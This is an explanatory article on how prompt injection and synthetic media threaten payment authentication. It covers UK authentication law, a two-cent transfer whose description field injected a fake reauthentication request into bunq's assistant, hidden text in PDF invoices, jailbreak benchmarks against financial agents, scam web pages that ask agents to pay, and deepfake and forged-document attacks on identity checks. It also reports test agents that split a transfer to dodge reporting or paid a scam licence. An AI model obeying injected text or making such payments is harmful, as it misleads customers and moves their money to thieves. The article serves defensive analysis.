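# Prompt injection and synthetic media as attacks on the authentication of payments

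## What does a payment system check, and where does AI now sit in those checks?

Attackers can use prompt injection and synthetic media to get past the checks between a payment request and the transfer of money. Prompt injection is text, images or sound that make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Synthetic media are faces, voices, videos or documents that software has generated or altered, including deepfakes. Both matter to payments because banks, their suppliers and their customers now use AI for parts of the checking and, more recently, for parts of the payment process itself.

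The FBI first gave AI-related fraud its own label in its figures for 2025. *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, a 2026 article by Qasim, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. These were roughly 2% of the cybercrime complaints the FBI received and a little over 4% of the losses. Qasim thinks the count is probably low because it includes only cases where the victim recognised the AI and reported it. The count also covers AI-driven scams in general, so it doesn't measure how often a bank's own checks failed.

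### A £900 invoice

Suppose a timber merchant emails a £900 invoice to a joinery firm with an owner and two employees, and the owner pays it from the firm's bank account.

The first check happened long before the invoice, when the owner opened that account. The bank, or a company it hired, asked for a selfie and a photograph of a passport or driving licence, compared the two faces, and looked the firm up in the company register. This is identity proofing, which ties a new account to a real person, and later checks depend on it. In PSR's *Guidelines for identity verification, authentication and risk assessment* (2017), guidance for British payment providers, authenticating a payment request means establishing that it came from the person whose identity the provider verified earlier. If the provider verified a fake identity, even a flawless login afterwards proves only that whoever used that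 identity has returned.

When the invoice arrives, the owner logs in. The bank asks for a password or PIN and a second proof, usually a fingerprint or confirmation that the owner has their registered phone. With some exemptions, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the main UK law on the subject, require this two-part check, called strong customer authentication, when a customer views an account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud.

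The owner then adds the payee by copying the timber merchant's name, sort code and account number from the invoice into the banking app. Banks commonly consider a new payee risky enough to require extra proof of identity, called a step-up check, and most UK banks also compare the name typed in with the name on the receiving account. The joinery firm has to check for itself whether the merchant sent the invoice and whether the account number on it is the merchant's, which a three-person office may do by glancing at the logo.

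The owner then approves £900 to that payee. For a remote payment, the bank must link its check to the specific amount and payee, a requirement known as dynamic linking. In the background, fraud-scoring software weighs factors such as the device, the amount and how new the payee is, and can let the payment through, ask for another proof or hold it. A larger company might want a second person to sign off, but here the owner approves the payment alone.

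The payment settles in seconds through Faster Payments, which Britain launched in 2008. The merchant's bank credits the account number in the message, and neither bank normally asks to see the invoice. According to the government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), firms can now delay certain payments by up to 72 hours, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer into paying and they need more time to contact the customer.

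Account recovery falls outside the main sequence of checks. If the owner loses the phone some months later, the bank repeats some form of identity proofing, by selfie, phone call or security questions, and then registers a new phone. Anyone who passes that check gets working credentials for every payment that follows.

### Who is asking, and did they agree?

Authentication establishes that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation establishes that a particular action, here sending £900 to the timber merchant, is allowed and that the payer consented to it. The authentication layer is all the checks of identity and consent between the request and the movement of money.

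In UK law, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* distinguishes authentication from authorisation. Authentication is a procedure for verifying a user's identity or the valid use of a payment instrument, which can be a device or an agreed set of steps. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form the payer had agreed with the provider.

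Authentication and authorisation can fail separately. A thief who logs in with the owner's password and phone has beaten authentication, and the owner never consented. If a fraudster instead changes the account number on the invoice before the owner sees it, the bank identifies the right person, and that person approves £900 to the account shown on the screen. The payment meets the legal definitions of authenticated and authorised, but the money still goes to a thief. The industry calls this authorised push payment fraud.

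The difference appears again when a customer denies having authorised a payment. Under the Regulations, the provider must then prove that the payment was properly authenticated, accurately recorded and not affected by a technical breakdown. A bank's logs are good evidence of those things but much poorer evidence of what the customer understood and meant.

Consent to a series of payments matters more when software pays on someone's behalf, because the owner could agree once to a series of supplier payments and never look at the individual ones. The Regulations predate such software, and they define "agent" only as a person who acts for a payment firm in providing its services. The nearest thing to a customer's payment software is a payment initiation service, which sends an order to the customer's bank at the customer's request. Its provider must not change the amount, the payee or any other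 feature of the payment the customer specified. That rule does not protect an owner whose own invoice software picked the wrong payee before passing the order on.

### When two factors are really one

The law recognises three categories of authentication factor: something only the user knows (a password), something only the user holds (a phone or a card reader), and something inherent to the user (a face, a voice, a fingerprint). Strong customer authentication needs elements from at least two categories, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that this also applies under the EU's version of the rule. A password plus a memorable word therefore does not qualify, and neither does a face plus a voice. Excluding the second pair helps guard against forgery, because one recorded video call gives a forger material for both.

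Different categories are not enough by themselves. The elements must also be independent, meaning that the breach of one does not compromise the reliability of the others. Some invented numbers make the reason clear. Say an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the owner's password and a 1 in 100 chance of getting control of the phone. If the two events have nothing to do with each other, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If whatever yields the password also yields the phone, the chance of both is still 1 in 100, and the second factor has added only inconvenience. In symbols:

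P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A and B stand for the loss of the first and second factors. The security of the pair depends on the last term, the probability of B given A, which can be as high as 1 even if the second factor seems strong on its own.

The phone is the classic case of authentication factors losing their independence. *Response to discussion on RTS on strong customer authentication and secure communication*, submitted to the EBA, describes malware that takes over a phone's operating system. It can capture the password as the user types it and read the secret that the phone stores as proof of possession, so one breach exposes both factors. To address this risk, the UK technical standard, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires extra protection on multi-purpose devices, including separate secure areas for the software and mechanisms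 to ensure that nobody has altered the device.

Account recovery can undo the independence of authentication factors without any malware. If a selfie is enough to reset the password and register a new phone, a bank's two-factor login may in practice rely on one factor, because an attacker with a good enough fake of the owner's face can set a new password and register their own phone.

These rules are due to change. The government's consultation cites a review that found the standards behind strong customer authentication had reduced fraud but added burdensome friction for customers. Ministers have committed to start revoking the authentication regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, can write rules based more on outcomes. Under any new rules, the protection gained by adding a second check will still depend on how independent it is of the first.

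### The AI on the path

AI is now present at nearly every stage of the £900 payment, on both the bank's side and the firm's. The AI components differ greatly in the inputs they receive and the actions they can take.

| Component | Where it sits | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Account opening, recovery | Photos of passports, licences, company papers | Fill in the applicant's details; pass or flag the document |
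| Face check | Account opening, step-up checks, recovery | A selfie or short video, plus a reference photo | Pass or fail the match, and the test that a live person is present |
| Voice check | Telephone banking, recovery | The caller's speech, plus a stored voice sample | Pass or fail the caller |
| Fraud scoring | Login through to approval | Device, amount, payee, account history | Trigger a block, a delay or a step-up check |
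| Banking assistant | The bank's app | Customer messages, account records | Answer questions; with the right tools, start a transfer |
| Voice agent | The bank's call centre | The caller's words, account records | Answer and route calls; with the right tools, change account details |
| Invoice-handling agent | The firm's email and accounts | Supplier emails, invoices, ledgers | Enter a payee; draft or submit a payment |
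| Shopping agent | The buyer's side of a purchase | Web pages, product listings, seller messages | Choose goods and pay, often within a limit |

The first four return a verdict or data, and other software decides what to do with it. The other four are AI agents, or become agents when someone connects them to tools. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through software. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request such as "pay this sum to this account", and an ordinary program carries it out.

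Fraud scoring, which banks would like to rely on when other checks fail, has its own weaknesses. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI in finance, describes experiments on models that classify customers' transaction histories. Attackers who could not see inside the model changed its classification more than 80% of the time by altering one or two transaction records. That attack involves neither prompt injection nor synthetic media, but it is a reason not to count on the fraud score to catch everything the other checks miss.

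It is harder to establish how many firms already let agents handle money. In December 2025, The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing tasks. It also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial services firms would be using AI agents by the end of 2026, but that figure would include firms whose agents only answer questions. The regulator provides better evidence of where firms are heading. In late November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reported the FCA's view that firms are moving from experiments to deployment, and that its main concern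 is agents that go beyond giving information and start transactions or move money.

The Treasury's consultation goes further and describes agents that "analyse, initiate, approve, and execute" payments. If an agent only drafts the £900 payment, the owner still has to consent separately, but an agent that approves it carries out the authorisation step itself. The government is therefore asking whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating.

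Firms are trying several arrangements in the meantime. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes payment platforms that admit only registered agents, and prefunded wallets that let an agent spend up to a cap without asking the customer each time. Payment providers can also add automated checks that compare an agent's transaction with the user's original instructions. Registration authenticates the agent's program but gives the bank no information about what the program read just before the payment. A spending cap limits the loss but does not ensure that any single payment is correct.

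### One channel for instructions and data

What an agent reads matters so much because a language model receives its task and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, the small chunks into which models divide text. Suppose the joinery firm's software tells a model to read each invoice, extract the payee and the amount, and queue the payment. The software joins these instructions to the text of the timber merchant's invoice, and the model then computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. Developers can put markers around the invoice, and training can make a model favour the developer's text over any other. These measures make words in the invoice less likely to work as part of the task, but nothing in the mechanism prevents it.

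Older systems had the same problem and solved it by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models with an older telephone network, in which control signals travelled on the same line as voices and a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Similarly, in an SQL injection attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. A parameterised query prevents this by fixing the command in advance, so the database always treats what the visitor types only as data.

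A language model has no separate channel for commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may therefore never be fully cured as SQL injection can be. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. His rule of thumb is to assume that an attacker could do as much damage through the model as with direct access to its tools. The worst case may be a wrong entry in a form for a document reader, but it is one or more payments for the joinery firm's invoice agent.

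### Two attacks, and two meanings of "injection"

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types instructions to the model, and indirect when the instructions are in material that someone else gives the model to process. An invoice containing instructions for the software that reads it would be an indirect injection. To send it, the attacker needs only an email address that accepts attachments, not a login at the firm or the bank.

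Synthetic media can enter an identity check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows a fake to a real sensor, for instance by wearing a mask or holding a screen up to the camera. In a capture injection attack, the fraudster feeds synthetic video or audio to the bank's software in place of the camera or microphone signal.

Capture injection and prompt injection are unrelated. Capture injection replaces a sensor's signal, while prompt injection inserts instructions into a model's input, and a defence against one does not by itself stop the other. The literature seldom notes the difference. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists new controls for "injection attacks and forged media" in its digital identity guidelines, where "injection" refers to faked camera feeds. Zeng and colleagues use the word in both senses within a few pages.

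Their survey also distinguishes the two attacks by what they target. Prompt injection targets a system's execution logic, they write, while deepfakes target its verification layer. In the £900 payment, hidden text in the invoice corrupts authorisation by changing what the firm's agent does with the invoice, without affecting the owner's identity. A forged face at account recovery changes whom the bank believes it is serving, which corrupts authentication even though the payment software is untouched. A bank could assign the two attacks to different teams.

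The survey's examples fit that division less neatly. Zeng and colleagues list the software that reads identity documents for banks among the likely targets of indirect prompt injection, which would put an attack on execution logic inside the verification layer. They also include "CEO fraud", where a synthetic voice or video of an executive steers a company's decision to pay. The employee who sends the money may have logged in properly, but the fake has influenced the approval. They trace both attacks to a common weakness, which is that the systems accept fluent language and realistic pictures or sound as genuine. Whether the division holds in practice depends largely on which models banks use in their identity checks. A conventional face matcher reduces two images to numbers and measures the distance between them, so it has no instructions to follow. A general-purpose model that also reads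 any words in the photograph could follow instructions written there.

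## How does text written by an attacker reach an AI component in a payment pipeline?

A prompt injection begins with text that an attacker writes and a model later reads. Attackers seldom need to break into a payment system to place that text, because these systems routinely accept text from strangers, such as transfer references, descriptions of goods on invoices, and customers' accounts of disputes. The people who designed these fields expected a clerk to read them or a database to store them, and did not plan for software that might act on the contents.

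### Who can write to what the model reads

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Which component reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | Anyone who can send the customer money | Banking assistant |
| Merchant data, such as trading names and product listings | The merchant, or anyone who registers as one | Banking assistant, shopping agent |
| Invoices and other PDFs | Suppliers, people posing as suppliers, applicants for an account | Invoice-handling agent, document reader |
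| Emails | Anyone who has the address | Invoice-handling agent |
| Support messages | Customers, and anyone claiming to be one | Banking assistant, voice agent |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often sellers and commenters | Shopping agent |
| Stored customer notes | Bank staff, or software that summarises what customers said | Banking assistant, voice agent |

Vissers and Van hamme (2026) list most of these fields in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* and warn that many were never meant to separate trusted instructions from everything else. Photographs and recordings can also carry instructions, and a merchant's listing can influence a shopping agent's choice, but both raise separate problems.

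The attacker has to reveal more at some entry points than at others. To send a transfer, the attacker needs to use a bank account whose holder's identity the bank has checked, although that holder may be someone else. Sending an email doesn't require an identity check.

An attacker's text can reach an AI component through stored notes, which hide where the text came from. Suppose a caller dictates a complaint to the joinery firm's bank, and an employee pastes it into the firm's record. Months later, a voice agent opens that record to answer a question about a payment. The caller's words now look like the bank's own note, and a filter that checks incoming messages may not check the bank's database.

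Most of these entry points suit indirect injection, because ordinary software fetches the record, email or page when someone other than the attacker asks a question.

### A two-cent transfer to a bunq customer

Vissers and Van hamme tested this route on the AI assistant of bunq, which they describe as Europe's second-largest digital bank, with more than 20 million customers. They published the case in April 2026 through the security company Blue41.

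The tester's only action was to send the target customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer then opened the banking app and asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions, bunq's software fetched the transaction records, including the two-cent transfer, and passed them to the language model. The model followed the instructions in the description and produced a false request, presented as coming from the bank, for the customer to reauthenticate.

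No money moved, and the assistant did not need a payment tool. The attack undermined customers' own checks on whether a message really comes from their bank. Someone who distrusts a text message can check the bank's app, but here the false message was in the app. The assistant could also mention real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email usually can't.

A password alone should not satisfy strong customer authentication. If the customer also hands over a one-time code, a thief might be able to pass by entering both before the code expires.

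bunq already had filters. They caught a crude injection with high confidence, but the text that worked contained none of the usual giveaway phrases and looked much like ordinary transaction data. It became dangerous only when the software placed it in the prompt alongside the customer's question and account records. A filter that examines one description at a time can't see that combination.

The testers and the bank discussed several remedies:

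- keeping transaction descriptions out of the prompt unless the question requires them
- separating data from instructions more clearly
- restricting the links the assistant can show
- monitoring its answers for unusual behaviour

Vissers and Van hamme report that they and bunq then confirmed that the bank's measures had fixed the vulnerability. They don't say which of the four measures the bank chose. The first would help least in this case, since a customer who asks about recent transactions probably wants the descriptions. Restricting links would make it harder for the customer's reply to reach the thief, though the model might still write a false request.

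Blue41 is a vendor with a commercial interest in the conclusion that filters alone are not enough. The case was a controlled demonstration, not a theft from a customer. It shows that the route existed at a large bank with filters in place, but not how often an attacker would have succeeded.

### A PDF with two readings

Unlike a payment reference, which a customer can see by scrolling down far enough, an invoice can contain text that its human reader cannot see.

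A PDF is largely a list of drawing commands that specify which letters to draw, where to put them, and in what font, size and colour. When the joinery firm's owner opens the timber merchant's invoice, the viewer follows those commands to display the page. A text extractor collects the letters and often discards the rest. If the invoice contains an extra paragraph that is white on a white background, beyond the edge of the page or underneath a picture, the owner sees a normal £900 invoice, but the model also receives the hidden paragraph.

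*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) catalogues these methods for PDFs and web pages, including fonts that display a different character from the one stored in the file. Extraction tools can also produce different text from the same file. Murray describes hidden text that a common extraction tool skips but that ChatGPT can still read from the uploaded file. A company could therefore scan an invoice with one program, find nothing, and send it to a model that receives more text than the scanner did.

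Murray's own tool checks for the mismatch directly. It extracts the text and searches for passages that resemble instructions to a model. It then makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should be, reads the image with character-recognition software, and compares the two versions to find hidden words, which are in the file but missing from the image. The tool found the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray built to test it, and its false-alarm rate across a larger collection was about 0.09%. However, its default search starts from ten sample phrases, most of them suited to academic peer review or job applications. An instruction to replace a supplier's account number might not resemble any of them closely enough to trigger the comparison.

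In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a much larger test. They generated 4,983 harmless one-page documents, including invoices and receipts, and made copies with hidden instructions that looked the same on screen. They also made harmless variants of the originals, so that a detector could not score well just by recognising the software that produced the files. The full set has 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 contain hidden instructions.

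The test set had 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that looks for injections in text, caught about a quarter of the injected files when it received only the extracted text. A hybrid detector that examined both the words and the drawing commands caught 971 of the 973, with 78 false alarms. The best detector that used only the drawing commands scored 0.651 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.960 for the hybrid.

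A simple word-counting model achieved a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian rightly discounted the result because the model had relied partly on marker words that their own software inserted into the injected files.

The hybrid detector wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files overall, but nearly all of these false alarms must have fallen on the harmless variants and almost none on the clean originals. On a balanced set of the 973 injected files and 973 harmless variants, the detector was right 95.9% of the time, which means it made about 80 mistakes. Two of those were missed injections, so about 78 were false alarms on the variants, a rate of about 8%. If a tenth of a company's 10,000 invoices resembled those variants, the detector would hold up about 80 legitimate bills.

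The detector also did badly on some ways of hiding text that were not in its training data. When the message was spread across the document as an acrostic, the detector scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not test scanned documents or attackers who adapt to the detector. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model would have followed the hidden instructions, so a business can't use it to estimate how many payments would have been misdirected.

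### Attacks that arrive as ordinary requests

In a support chat, the attacker doesn't need to hide the text, because they can type directly to the agent. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to hostile requests in 31 simulated financial workflows, such as approving loans, reviewing insurance claims and checking international transfers. Each simulation has permission checks, an audit log and a database that the agent can change, so *FinVault* could judge an attack by what happened in the system, such as an approval above the credit limit, instead of what the agent wrote.

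The researchers defined 107 weak points based on real regulatory violations and attacked each with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks. Two techniques were prompt injections that imitated system messages or the data in a tool call. Four were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, for instance by giving it a role to play or presenting the request as hypothetical. In the other two, the attacker posed as someone in authority or claimed the request was urgent.

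| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weak points that at least one technique broke |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The table shows five of the ten models tested. Newer models have since overtaken all ten, so the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves. The last column matters more to a bank whose attackers can try again. Haiku falls below Sonnet in that column because attackers found a way through more of its weak points, although it resisted slightly more attacks.

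Successful attacks on Haiku were concentrated at certain weak points. If every attack had an independent 6.7% chance of working, eight attempts would break about 43% of the weak points. The measured figure was 26%, so some weak points must have failed repeatedly while others resisted every attempt. A bank that knows which ones fail most often could take those decisions away from the model.

Two of the published examples suggest where the weak points may be. In the first, someone posing as a colleague asked the agent to finish approving a loan of 1.5 million yuan for a customer earning 15,000 a month. The agent had an explicit limit of 15 times monthly income and refused. In the second, the attacker presented a request as a system test, and the agent split an international transfer of 1,000,000 into ten parts, which is a way to stay under the threshold at which a bank must report transfers.

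FinVault also reports success rates of about 6% to 41% for a category called "payment and settlement", but these are a poor guide to payments, and the overall rates are safer to use. The category includes credit-report corrections and checks on how borrowers spend their loans, while the benchmark lists the review of international transfers under securities.

Every attack in FinVault arrives in the user's own message. The results therefore apply to a banking assistant or a support agent that a stranger can talk to. They don't show how often the joinery firm's agent, working for an honest user, would follow instructions that an attacker hid in an invoice.

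### A language model that marks the security questions

Most of the components discussed so far run after a login or alongside it. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) propose making a language model part of the identity check itself.

Conventional security questions require the exact answer on file, so a customer who adds a word or rephrases it may be locked out. One proposed design addresses this by having a model write the questions and reference answers from the customer's personal details or recent account activity. The customer replies in ordinary language, and the model decides whether the reply means the same as the reference answer.

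A second program turns both answers into lists of numbers, called vectors, and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the vectors for the customer's answer and the reference answer. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the designer sets the minimum score for a pass. The system lets in customers who answer enough questions correctly.

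Chan and Chan tried this on 1,000 questions with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The system accepted 99.5% of reworded correct answers and 0.1% of wrong answers.

The judging prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the customer's reply, so someone who has not yet proved their identity writes part of the text that the judge model processes. An attacker who can't answer the question could instead write a reply designed to make the judge accept it, and acceptance counts towards a login. Chan and Chan tested only reworded correct answers and ordinary wrong ones, not injection, so the 0.1% figure does not cover replies designed to manipulate the judge.

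The similarity score could be a useful safeguard, because the program that calculates it does not follow instructions. But it protects the system only if a low score can block an answer that the model approved. Otherwise, an attacker only has to manipulate the model. The paper describes the rule in two ways. In one passage, a high score can get an answer accepted even though the model rejected it. In the experiments, a threshold of 1 lets through only exact matches, which implies that a low score can block an approved answer. An attacker would then need text that both manipulates the model and resembles an answer they don't know.

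Drawing the questions from account activity also gives attackers a route that may not require injection. An attacker who has just sent the customer €0.02 knows the amount, date and reference of that transfer, and can answer truthfully if the model asks about it.

### Payment instructions on live web pages

Security companies have found public web pages containing instructions for AI agents to pay someone. Several reports about these pages do not clearly distinguish attempted attacks from attacks that caused losses.

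*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes four such cases. One page pushed agents towards a paid subscription, another towards a donation, and a third towards running shoes. In the fourth case, two websites carried instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 rated all four as high severity, but based the ratings on the attacker's intent because it had little information about which injections worked. It reported no completed payments.

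*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which Sewani wrote for the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, describes another set of pages. Two concern payments, and one of these is the $5,000 PayPal request, on a website Unit 42 had already listed. Sewani called it a weaponised payload because it specified the amount, the link and the steps. That is a reasonable inference about the attacker's intentions, but it isn't evidence that any agent paid.

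In September, PowerDMARC, an email security company, retold the story in broader terms, writing that hackers were deploying such payloads "in routine documents to hijack financial AI assistants". Sewani had found the PayPal request in a comment in the code of a public web page, not in a document sent to a bank. A reader of all three accounts could easily count three attacks, although they describe the same PayPal request.

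Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the summer of 2026, is the most detailed test of a live payment scam, a web page that posed as documentation for programming software. Hidden text on the page told agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and the site also offered the option to pay in cryptocurrency. Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. The agent made the payment when running on 4 of the 26 models tested.

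The only payments the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The page also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent sent it. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reported the wallet's history correctly and quoted a Zscaler research director who suspects that the attacker kept the requested sums small to avoid fraud alerts and fit within agents' spending limits.

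The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless says that the two campaigns Zscaler found led to financial losses. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and neither Zscaler's research nor the original reports by Unit 42 and Sewani document any such losses.

There may also be fewer separate attackers than the number of reports suggests. Zscaler linked the scam it reported to ten websites promoted through a single account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One of the ten is the running-shoe site that Unit 42 described in March.

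In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections, and fewer than 2% came from comments and other user posts. Common aims included disrupting AI systems, keeping them away from content and improving someone's reputation. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the page kept its original structure. Summarising a page is much less risky than making a payment, so these rates may not apply to agents that can pay.

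Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, attempts at search promotion and efforts to deter AI readers. The injections showed little sophistication, but Google detected 32% more malicious ones in February 2026 than in November 2025.

Both surveys began by searching for known phrases, so they would probably have missed an injection worded like the one that got past bunq's filters. They also covered only the public web. Emails, invoices and payment references are more directly connected to bank transfers, but outsiders can't crawl them.

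## How do synthetic faces and documents pass remote identity checks?

Fraudsters use synthetic faces and documents mainly to try to pass identity proofing, which the joinery firm's owner went through when opening the firm's bank account, and the similar check that a bank may run when someone tries to recover an account.

### From photograph to decision

Suppliers combine the steps differently, but a typical remote check runs like this:

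1. Document capture: the owner photographs a passport with a phone. Some apps also ask for a short video of the document being tilted, so that the hologram changes.
2. Data extraction: software reads the name, date of birth and passport number, and crops out the portrait. It compares the printed details with the machine-readable zone, the lines of characters at the foot of the page, and looks for signs of forgery such as a wrong font.
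3. Face comparison: the owner takes a selfie. A face matcher scores how similar the selfie and the portrait are, and a score above a set threshold counts as a match. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers, but also more people who have aged since their passport photo.
4. Liveness check: software tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. An active check asks the owner to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while a passive check only analyses the image or video.
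5. Decision: the bank accepts the applicant, refuses them or passes the case to an employee.

Face comparison establishes only that two images resemble each other, so a fraudster opening an account in a victim's name can fake either the document or the face. If the fraudster forges a passport with the victim's details and the fraudster's own photo, a real selfie will pass the face comparison and the liveness check, and only the document inspection can detect the fraud. If the fraudster uses the victim's stolen passport, the document is genuine, but the fraudster has to imitate the victim's face. The fraudster also has to imitate the victim's face at account recovery if the bank compares the new selfie with one it already holds.

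### Showing the camera a fake, or replacing the camera

In a presentation attack, a forged card has to get past the document inspection, and a mask or a face on a screen has to get past the liveness check. Both leave physical traces. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) explains that printing leaves patterns of dots, and photographing a screen leaves moiré, a wavy interference pattern. Many detectors look for these traces.

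A capture injection attack skips the capture step, so there is no paper, screen or mask to detect. The injected face still has to resemble the portrait to pass the face comparison. The liveness check may offer some protection if it requires an unpredictable movement, which the fake has to reproduce on demand. But a check that only detects masks and screens can do very well in tests and still miss an injected video.

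Little public data exists on how common capture injection is. Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance* cites a 1,151% increase in injection attacks over a year, a figure from iProov, a vendor of liveness checks. That is about 12.5 times as many attacks as before, but the article doesn't give the starting number or the share that succeeded.

### Attacks accepted and customers refused

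Each of these checks has two error rates, the share of attacks it accepts and the share of genuine users it rejects. Testing standards for liveness checks abbreviate these as APCER and BPCER, respectively. Changing the threshold usually lowers one and raises the other.

Take a hypothetical bank with 100,000 applicants, of whom 0.5%, or 500, are attackers. Its check accepts 5% of attacks and rejects 2% of genuine users. That lets 25 attacks through and stops 475, but it also refuses 1,990 of the 99,500 genuine applicants. The share of alarms that are right is:

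475 / (475 + 1,990) ≈ 19%

About four in five of the people the bank turns away are genuine, because genuine applicants outnumber attackers by 199 to 1. If only 0.05% of applicants were attackers, about 2% of the people turned away would be attackers. An employee who reviews these rejections will mostly see genuine applicants, and may get into the habit of approving them.

The rates are also per attempt. If the attempts were independent, a fraudster who could try five times would have a 23% chance of getting through at least once.

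A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. At this bank, a program that accepted everybody would be right 99.5% of the time. Chris Allgrove, who runs a biometric testing laboratory, said in a webinar covered by Biometric Update that "every vendor has had 99.9 percent accuracy".

### How good are the forged documents?

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested whether publicly available image models could create a document from scratch, place a clean template in a realistic scene, replace a portrait and insert text. The models reproduced layouts and colours well, although requests for a Californian driving licence tended to produce pictures of bears. They were much worse at manufacturing details such as engraved portraits, fine security patterns and tiny print, which they tended to smooth away or garble. Changing the portrait often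 damaged the background elsewhere on the card.

Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries that would satisfy a document expert. That conclusion comes from one person's inspection of selected examples, without a pass rate or a test against a bank's software. Vinogradov also points out that blur, compression and bad lighting hide the details that reveal a forgery, and a bank often has only a phone photograph.

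Criminals can forge identity documents without a model that can draw a whole passport. OnlyFake, an underground website, sold fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Das and colleagues report that its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents. Vinogradov suspects that the site mostly filled in templates with ordinary editing tools and used AI for extras such as portraits and signatures.

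Das and colleagues also tested nine publicly available detection models on images of forged and genuine identity documents. To make the forgeries, they used generative editing to put new faces and text into the layouts of real identity cards, printed 140 of the results on plastic, and photographed each with four devices. The genuine set contained 136 images. At the default threshold, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the forgeries. With the threshold tight enough to accept only 1% of forgeries, every model rejected at least 73% of the genuine documents.

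Four of the nine systems were general-purpose models such as GPT-5, which newer versions have since replaced. The other five were research detectors tested on unfamiliar documents. Commercial suppliers train their detectors on large private collections and have done better in competitions, so a bank's supplier may well beat these results.

### Detectors that look for the seam

Altering one field of a genuine document leaves everything else on it authentic. For *FantasyID* (2025), Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues printed 362 invented identity cards, photographed or scanned them, and edited the images. They then ran four existing detectors, using thresholds that had let through 10% of forgeries on a separate set of cards. On the test cards, the detectors accepted 4% to 8% of forgeries but rejected 48% to 93% of unaltered cards. The two best detectors caught nearly all the text edits but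 missed 28% and 35% of the face swaps.

The 2025 DeepID Challenge, a later contest that Das and colleagues review, seems to contradict this. None of the 26 teams built a detector that could reliably locate small text edits in digitally altered documents. Their scores for marking the altered pixels were close to zero, the level expected from chance. But these scores measure how well a detector finds the altered area, not the share of forged documents it would accept.

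Much of the difference comes from how the forgers hid their edits. In FantasyID, the text edits had simple edges that the two best detectors were good at finding, while the face-swapping tool blurred its edges. In the contest, the difficult text edits used Poisson blending, which merges a patch smoothly into its surroundings. These detectors mostly find the seam around an edit, so a false date of birth with a well-hidden seam looks much like a true one to them.

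*Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (2026) proposes examining the photo and each text field separately and flagging the document if any of them looks forged. That makes sense because a small edit fills much more of its own field than of the whole card. But checking more fields also produces more false alarms. If a document had five fields and each detector wrongly flagged 2% of genuine ones, independently of the others, the system would flag almost 10% of genuine documents.

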